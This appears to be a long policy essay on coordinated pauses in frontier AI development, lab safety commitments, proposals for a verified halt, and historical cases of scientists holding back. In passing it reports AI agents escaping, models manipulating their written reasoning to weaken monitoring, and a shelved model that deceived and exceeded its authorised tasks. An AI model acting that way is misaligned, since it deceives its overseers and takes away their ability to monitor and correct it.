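Later in 2023, Anthropic made its own promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors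 are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had found that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even an extensive laboratory trial left the real danger unclear. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards, such as security that could stop the world's best state hackers.

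Blurred thresholds are a real problem, but the last reason is a poor one for dropping a promise to pause, since a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such promises from labs. This loss of trust harms more than Anthropic's reputation, because in an assurance game each lab needs to believe the others' promises.

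The new policy does include promises that apply once a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or once automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

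Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. The omission already matters because Anthropic now says it has reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Asking for brakes

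On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped.

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 within days, according to Willison. The signatories asked for an international effort to build the tools for pacing, not for a slowdown. After talking to them, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said that many don't want a pause but want the option of one and an outside party to support it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that labs want neutral, government-backed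 guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count made soon after the launch that compared signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's. Musk's SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence may matter more than the total number of signatures, because the least willing lab can keep the others racing.

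One signer, Dean Ball, had changed his position. In 2025 he argued that any prohibition would need a global body with almost unchecked power. After joining OpenAI, he wrote that an agreement between the United States and China seemed to be enough to begin with, and that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

Nate Soares thought the letter was far too soft. He objected that it began by saying a much better future "is not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was weak but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger letter. He is probably right, but the soft wording also meant that signing committed nobody to giving anything up. The letter is therefore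 good evidence that staff at rival labs are worried, but only weak evidence that their employers would hold back if the others did.

Competition law is also an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed. Even two labs that trusted each other completely might need the government's permission to slow down together.

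### What labs have done alone

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this check is weakening because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, have become better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

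Yet OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki thinks is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that he doesn't think greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. He is describing a prisoner's dilemma. In the same week, Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025.

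Pachocki's best argument for speed is cyber defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks people have only a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models. He warned against making this an excuse for recklessness. He hoped it would become common for labs to slow down voluntarily until they shared a safety standard, and said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but didn't say what would make that necessary.

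OpenAI has held back at least twice. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the July breach had forced the company to pause training its models, though by 28 August it was training a model stronger than Astra. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

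A lab can therefore hold back a finished model while others go on, and lose only weeks. But this case was easy because customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. A lab that cancels a release can also still use the model in its own research, and the danger of automated AI development comes from that internal use.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their work. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. Altman, Musk and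 Demis Hassabis backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this difference to the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Amodei also defended the six-week delay to the company's next model as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

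In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. He now thought that slowing to 85 was closer to what Amodei was proposing.

The arithmetic mostly supports Häggström, who assumes six more generations of models before AI reaches the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. The longer waits in the law Amodei proposes might provide roughly that much time, but the 14-day waits in his company's policy would not. Even these totals overstate the delay,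 because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. An agreement among leading firms to slow down would also look like a cartel to anyone who doubted the danger.

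But parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period would slow the lab with the strongest model most, since it has the most to gain from using that model in research. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Whatever Amodei's motives, lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by having people outside the labs set the thresholds and exempting small developers.

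### Who would stop if the others did?

Under a conditional pause, a lab keeps working until its rivals agree to stop too, which avoids the main objection to stopping alone. This can work in an assurance game, where each lab wants to keep the promise once it trusts the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs enforcement. In either case, if the promise depends on every competitor stopping, one unwilling company can prevent the pause, and the others can blame it for their own failure to stop. A promise that depends only on the two or three strongest labs stopping is easier to trigger but leaves other labs free to catch up.

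| Position in 2026 | What it offers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Delay of its most capable models | A clear lead, or strong safety at all close rivals |
| Anthropic's June proposal | A pause across labs in several countries | Others joining, with verification |
| Amodei in November | Pacing by law, but no pause | Legislation |
| Pachocki, for OpenAI | Withholding further scaling | OpenAI's own judgement |
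| *Pacing the Frontier* | No promise to stop | Not applicable |

None of these is a plain promise to stop training if named rivals do. Anthropic came closest in June. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes its proposal as a synchronised suspension by well-resourced labs in several countries. That would need the United States and China to take part.

By November, Amodei was rejecting a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two positions are compatible if the company wants the option to pause later but not to pause now. But only the first of his reasons would disappear if every rival agreed to stop, so Anthropic might refuse a conditional pause even if its rivals accepted it.

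### What a verified halt would need

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the two countries, that would eventually include nearly every other state.

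The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the one in the Sanders bill, and it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

Inspectors can't count operations without knowing where the chips are. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them, and look for existing ones through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total for 16 in 2025, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen running at half that speed would take about four years to reach the banned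 level, but only two weeks to reach 10^22 operations. The limit would stop a small hidden cluster from doing a large run quickly.

Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because better methods reduce the computing power a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today, and nobody would have to report it. They would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. They think this ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is usually a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that the present course is a greater threat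 to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

If a country broke the agreement, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means. The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence.

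Governments could use the plan to detect a large secret training run, since it would need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The plan would be much less reliable against a small team with a better idea. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments must stop before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI research, because inspectors would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Models already do much of that research, so a halt now would probably need these more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

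### The argument from China

Many people who accept everything above still oppose slowing down because they think China would take the lead. Anthropic has made a strong version of this argument. It describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies overtake American ones with the help of American computing power. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules for AI, and the best models make repression possible on a huge scale. Someone who shares this fear might accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to prevent it. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity is high, so even a leader who wants to be careful can't risk it.

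Fear of being overtaken is a good reason not to stop alone for long, but a weaker reason to go as fast as possible. A country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety, and it can slow its rival without speeding up itself. Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls on AI chips, and there is some evidence that such controls work. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. But the American lead is small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones in December. A wait of 60 to 90 days on each new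 model would therefore use up much of the lead unless China accepted a similar rule.

China's willingness is therefore crucial, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed but better than people who make this argument usually assume. The White House announced an incident hotline with China during a state visit in September. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative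 outlet.

None of this is an offer to stop, and Chinese labs are still releasing stronger models. The Fudan centre also treats Anthropic's warnings as partly corporate positioning, much as Sacks does. But if Chinese leaders believe what Qiushi printed, they have their own reason to avoid an uncontrolled race. Both countries may then be in an assurance game, while each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma.

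American policy could make that mistake harder to correct. A government that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it there, particularly when the country proposing the freeze also restricts its access to chips. But a freeze would also stop the leader from pulling further ahead, a prospect that tight chip controls make more worrying for China. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute criticises Amodei's plan because it starts with a coalition of democracies. The essay argues that developing countries are especially exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks, and are unlikely to cooperate with a system designed without them.

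Distrust alone doesn't rule out an agreement. The investor's blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either. It proposes a coarse limit on adding computing capacity, which would delay recursive self-improvement because that depends on huge new data centres. This would be easier to check than a ban on research, though it would do little to slow improvements in training methods. The Toda essay adds that if verification is difficult, governments should start work on it sooner. They could begin by testing inspection methods on a few data centres in each country, without either side having to slow down first.

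## Have scientists held back before, and what came of it?

Physicists, engineers and biologists have all been asked to stop work that some of their colleagues considered too dangerous. Some quit on their own, thousands signed pledges, and a few fields agreed to pause certain experiments. Most of these attempts involved no inspectors or treaties, so they are evidence of how far restraint can go without enforcement.

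### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American-British atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

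Security officers produced a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that no other scientist left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

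The project tested a bomb less than seven months later. Rotblat's departure could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to follow him, because they didn't know his reasons. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, had an audience of millions. Rotblat had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

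Many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and he wondered why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. They kept working after Germany had given up its bomb project, which should worry anyone whose main reason for building superintelligence is that somebody else would.

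Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, tried persuasion. In 1939 he and a handful of others asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Time's *Doomsday* describes this appeal as an early example of scientists policing themselves, but a French team published its results anyway. The day after the first bomb test, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Harry Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), not to use atomic bombs in that war unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

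Truman apparently never saw the petition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms that promised the Japanese peaceful lives, and Japan did not accept them. An official could have claimed that this met the petition's condition, although the terms didn't mention atomic bombs. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published these details alongside the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

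### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In 1983 Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), "Star Wars". In the summer of 1985 four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge with no end date. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text published by the American Physical Society.

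By 13 May 1986, 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. One of the organisers told the Los Angeles Times that 57 percent of the faculty at the 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed (*Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*).

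The pledge failed as a strike. The SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. If half the applicants had withdrawn, it would still have had five proposals for every grant. The office's chief scientist, James Ionson, had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but after many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". Steve Nadis reported the remark in Science for the People in 1988.

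The organisers also wanted to deny the programme the prestige of leading universities while it was seeking money from Congress. They may have had some success. For fiscal 1987, Reagan requested $5.35 billion and Congress approved $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today. Scribner puts the request at $4.8 billion, so the cut was between 27 and 35 percent. But the budget was more than three times what the government had spent on such research in 1983. Congress had other reasons to cut, including technical studies critical of the programme and a dispute over an arms treaty. One congressional aide told Nadis that the pledge had contributed but couldn't say how much.

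Funding for the Strategic Defense Initiative fell sharply in the early 1990s, after Reagan had left office and the Cold War had ended. The government renamed the programme but never officially cancelled it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018).

A professor who refused SDI money could usually apply for another grant. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over who funded them, so for some the same pledge would have meant promising to resign. They instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the programme. Most engineers at frontier AI labs are in the same position as those staff. In a random sample of 549 physicists, 54 percent considered SDI a step in the wrong direction, but 77 percent still favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many signers may therefore have objected more to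 the programme's goals than to the experiments. Some critics of SDI also disliked the campaign. Ruina's *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues.

The computer scientist David Parnas gave up a place on an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He wrote that his refusal would not stop the programme, but that if everyone who knew it couldn't work refused, "there will be no program". The SDI office had more proposals than it could fund, which suggests that he underestimated how many people would never agree with him.

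In 1957, 18 prominent West German scientists declared that they would take no part in making atomic weapons, and the country never built any. Nadis thought their refusal had worked completely, but West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons, so the scientists don't deserve all the credit.

### Google and the Pentagon

In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The letter, excerpted in the Software Ethics Casebook, asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would not design AI for weapons.

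The Intercept (2018) revealed that Google, which had described Maven as a $9 million contract, expected it to grow to $250 million a year. That was still less than 0.2 percent of its parent company's revenue that year, so Google could afford to give in to its employees. They got Google to give up Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google's promise lasted until February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika then wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts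 doubt that this binds the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a protest letter, and that the total later reached about a thousand. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

A former employee who had resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons why the staff's position was weaker. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs, and managers hoped that AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. Rivals had accepted similar contracts. Anthropic was the exception, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

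In October 2026 two more people resigned from Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to military contracts rather than a future AI catastrophe (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely. Liguori said her own contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews). There is no sign so far that either resignation has changed the Pentagon contract.

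### The biologists' pauses

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the resulting microbes could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The 11 signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the main techniques and could have done the experiments themselves.

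The letter appeared in Science on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 the organisers held an international conference at Asilomar in California, attended by more than 130 scientists. The conference statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes the technique as having remarkable potential. Participants agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, but the riskiest experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

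The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules. Paul Berg, who had led the appeal, was unsure in 1977 whether he would do it again, though he said it had been right "in that time and place", as Distillations recounts. The pause delayed most researchers by only months, and it was universal only among scientists who published their work. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, yet in the same decade it set up a secret programme to develop them with genetic engineering.

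Flu researchers tried something similar in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. In January, 39 flu scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days, according to Lab Manager. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and said the DNA moratorium was the only other American example.

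Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, acknowledged that a 60-day pause was short but said the researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The NIH and other American agencies promised to observe the pause too. The scientists wanted time to explain the work's benefits and safety to the public, and to let governments review their policies, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*.

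The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, because some countries had met its aims and others were close. Forty scientists endorsed the letter, which supported resuming work in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The decision that it was time to resume the experiments was therefore made by people who wanted to resume them. The US government was more cautious, and from October 2014 to December 2017 it paused new funding for experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous.

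### One scientist who went ahead

Human gene editing is the closest precedent for the Statement on Superintelligence, because scientists set almost the same conditions. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They didn't appoint anyone to decide when society had reached that consensus.

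In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not publicly warned about them. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. By then a third child had been born from his experiments.

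Four months after the announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, called in Nature for governments to commit to a global moratorium, initially for perhaps five years. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. The restraint of thousands of other scientists probably kept such births rare and made He's conduct a scandal. But one determined person with a laboratory and access to fertility patients was enough to break it, and with superintelligence a single violation could kill everyone.

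### Stopping before anyone can start

Most biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, and life on Earth generally uses only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems that evolved to fight ordinary microbes might fail to recognise it, and it could multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". The group had 38 members, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). It included former front-runners in the field, some of whom had received a $3 million government grant in 2019 for work on mirror cells, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports. They placed the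 burden of proof on whoever wants to build the dangerous thing, as Olle Häggström does for AI.

A wider group of scientists, funders and policymakers has since signed a similar statement. Some of the signers nevertheless argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough. They say governments need to act before the technology exists, because afterwards it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that it is hard to decide where to draw the line, because mirror molecules could make useful medicines without forming a living cell. AI researchers have the same trouble separating safety research from capabilities research.

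In November 2026, Glickstein estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and described policy discussions as still emerging. Nobody has broken the agreement not to create it, but since nobody is able to yet, this is weak evidence of what researchers will do when they can. The agreement's main achievement is that the people closest to the technology gave up the goal while they had little to lose by doing so.

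### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. The numbers of groups are rough judgements.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Money at stake | End condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | One project, with no close rival by late 1944 | About $2 billion | Clear to Rotblat, but never adopted by the project | None on the project |
| "Star Wars" pledge, 1985 | Thousands of researchers | $3.5 billion in fiscal 1987 | None | The signers' word |
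| Project Maven, 2018 | Google and several rivals | $9 million, expected to reach $250 million a year | None | Company policy, later changed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Little at first | A conference, then agreed precautions | Peer pressure, then grant rules |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | A few dozen laboratories at most | Research grants | 60 days, then a policy review | Peer pressure and funders |
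| Edited babies, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Little so far, with a large potential market | Safety and social consensus, with no judge | National laws, which vary |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None yet | Small grants and possible medicines | Convincing evidence of safety | Voluntary so far |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of leading labs, with others months behind | Companies worth trillions of dollars | Disputed | Mostly company policy |

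The DNA and flu pauses stopped nearly all the work they covered, at least in open science. Both began with the people doing the work, who understood the danger and had something to give up. The pauses covered only certain experiments, so a biologist who put one aside could do another. Each pause also had a natural next step, either a conference or a policy review. And most of the researchers relied on public funders who could support the pause.

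Frontier AI shares the first of these advantages. Few labs can train the strongest models, and many of their employees, including some of the most senior, have asked for ways to slow down. A narrow pause is also possible in principle. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts one use of a new model but not others, much as Berg's letter covered only two kinds of experiment. But AI has no funder like the NIH with the power to veto research. The labs' money comes from investors and customers who want stronger models, so the closest equivalent is probably a government that controls the supply of chips.

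Rivalry between states is a greater difference. Governments wanted the atomic bomb, missile defence and military AI for their own security, and work on each continued after the researchers objected. No government thought its survival depended on research into making bird flu spread between ferrets. If American and Chinese leaders see superintelligence the way Groves saw the bomb, refusal by researchers is unlikely to stop them. If they see it more as biologists see mirror life, as dangerous in anyone's hands, the biological precedents are more encouraging.

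Timing also helped Berg and his colleagues, who acted before there was much of a biotechnology industry to object. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the industry's first companies, in 1976, two years after signing the letter. AI researchers had a similar opportunity when superintelligence seemed decades away, but now they have to ask for restraint from companies that already depend on progress in AI.

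### Are these cases chosen for success?

Asilomar may be famous because it worked, while people forget the appeals that everyone ignored, so it can't show on its own that scientists can generally stop dangerous work. But the cases here include at least as many failures as successes. Rotblat's colleagues finished the bomb, the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and He Jiankui ignored the summit. Even the two clearest successes were short pauses, after which researchers resumed much of the work. None of these cases shows scientists voluntarily giving up a lucrative technology for decades.

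Nobody has a complete list of such cases, though, and compiling one would be hard because failed appeals and successful refusals both leave few traces. John Trump, an engineer at MIT, could produce beams of charged particles powerful enough to attract people who wanted weapons. According to a colleague whom Nadis quotes, he used them for cancer research and sterilising sewage sludge instead. Historians cannot identify any weapon that he may have prevented. The success rate among famous cases is therefore weak evidence of how likely the next attempt is to work.

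It is also hard to tell which advantage mattered most, because the successful pauses involved few laboratories, little money and no obvious military benefit. Comparing two cases within one company avoids part of this problem. Google's staff protested against military AI in 2018 and 2026. They succeeded the first time, when the contract was small and managers worried about losing staff, and failed the second, when rivals had made similar deals and jobs were less secure. Far fewer people signed the 2026 protest, so weaker support may also explain the difference.

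## Is it fair to ask engineers to stop, and how may they be asked?

When David Parnas refused to advise on missile defence, he gave up a consulting fee and kept his career. An engineer who refuses to build stronger AI models may lose her job, a fortune in shares and, if she depends on a work visa, her right to stay in the country. Most of the people who want her to stop would lose nothing comparable. They may still be right to ask, but they have to explain why she should accept these losses. Some ways of asking would wrong her even if they are right about superintelligence.

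### Requests and demands

"Please stop" can be a plea for a favour, a piece of advice or an accusation. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* (Lewis, 2018) separates these by whether the speaker creates a new reason or points to an existing one, and by whether that reason is an obligation. The table applies the four resulting categories to a frontier lab.

| | The speaker creates the reason | The reason already exists |
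|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Command: a manager orders an engineer to halt a training run | Demand: a stranger tells her that she is endangering people and must stop |
| No obligation | Request: a friend asks her to turn down a job in capabilities research | Telling: a colleague shows her that a safety test doesn't work |

An engineer who receives a request to stop is free to decline, and nobody is entitled to be angry if she does. An asker who blames her for declining was therefore making a demand. A threat differs from both because it gives her a reason to comply by making her worse off if she refuses.

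Nate Soares called his 2023 appeal a request, but he also called the engineers' work highly anti-social. This implies that they already ought to stop, which makes the appeal a politely worded demand. Demands can be proper. Mossé, in *How Requests Create Reasons*, gives the example of a swimmer who asks a lifeguard to save a drowning friend. But anyone who makes a demand has to show that the other person has a duty, even if they call it a request. Jacob Coxon came closer to making a real request when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called on other staff to rethink their work.

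A request can give someone a new reason to act, which is puzzling. David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) starts with a writer who asks someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest them. That person has no reason to read it until the writer asks. Enoch argues that they had a conditional reason from the start, which was to help if the writer asked, and that asking makes the condition true.

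A grocer who raises the price of milk also gives customers a reason to shop elsewhere, but is not making a request. Enoch therefore adds three conditions about the asker's intentions. The asker must intend to give the other person a reason and communicate that intention, intend her to recognise it, and intend the reason to depend on that recognition.

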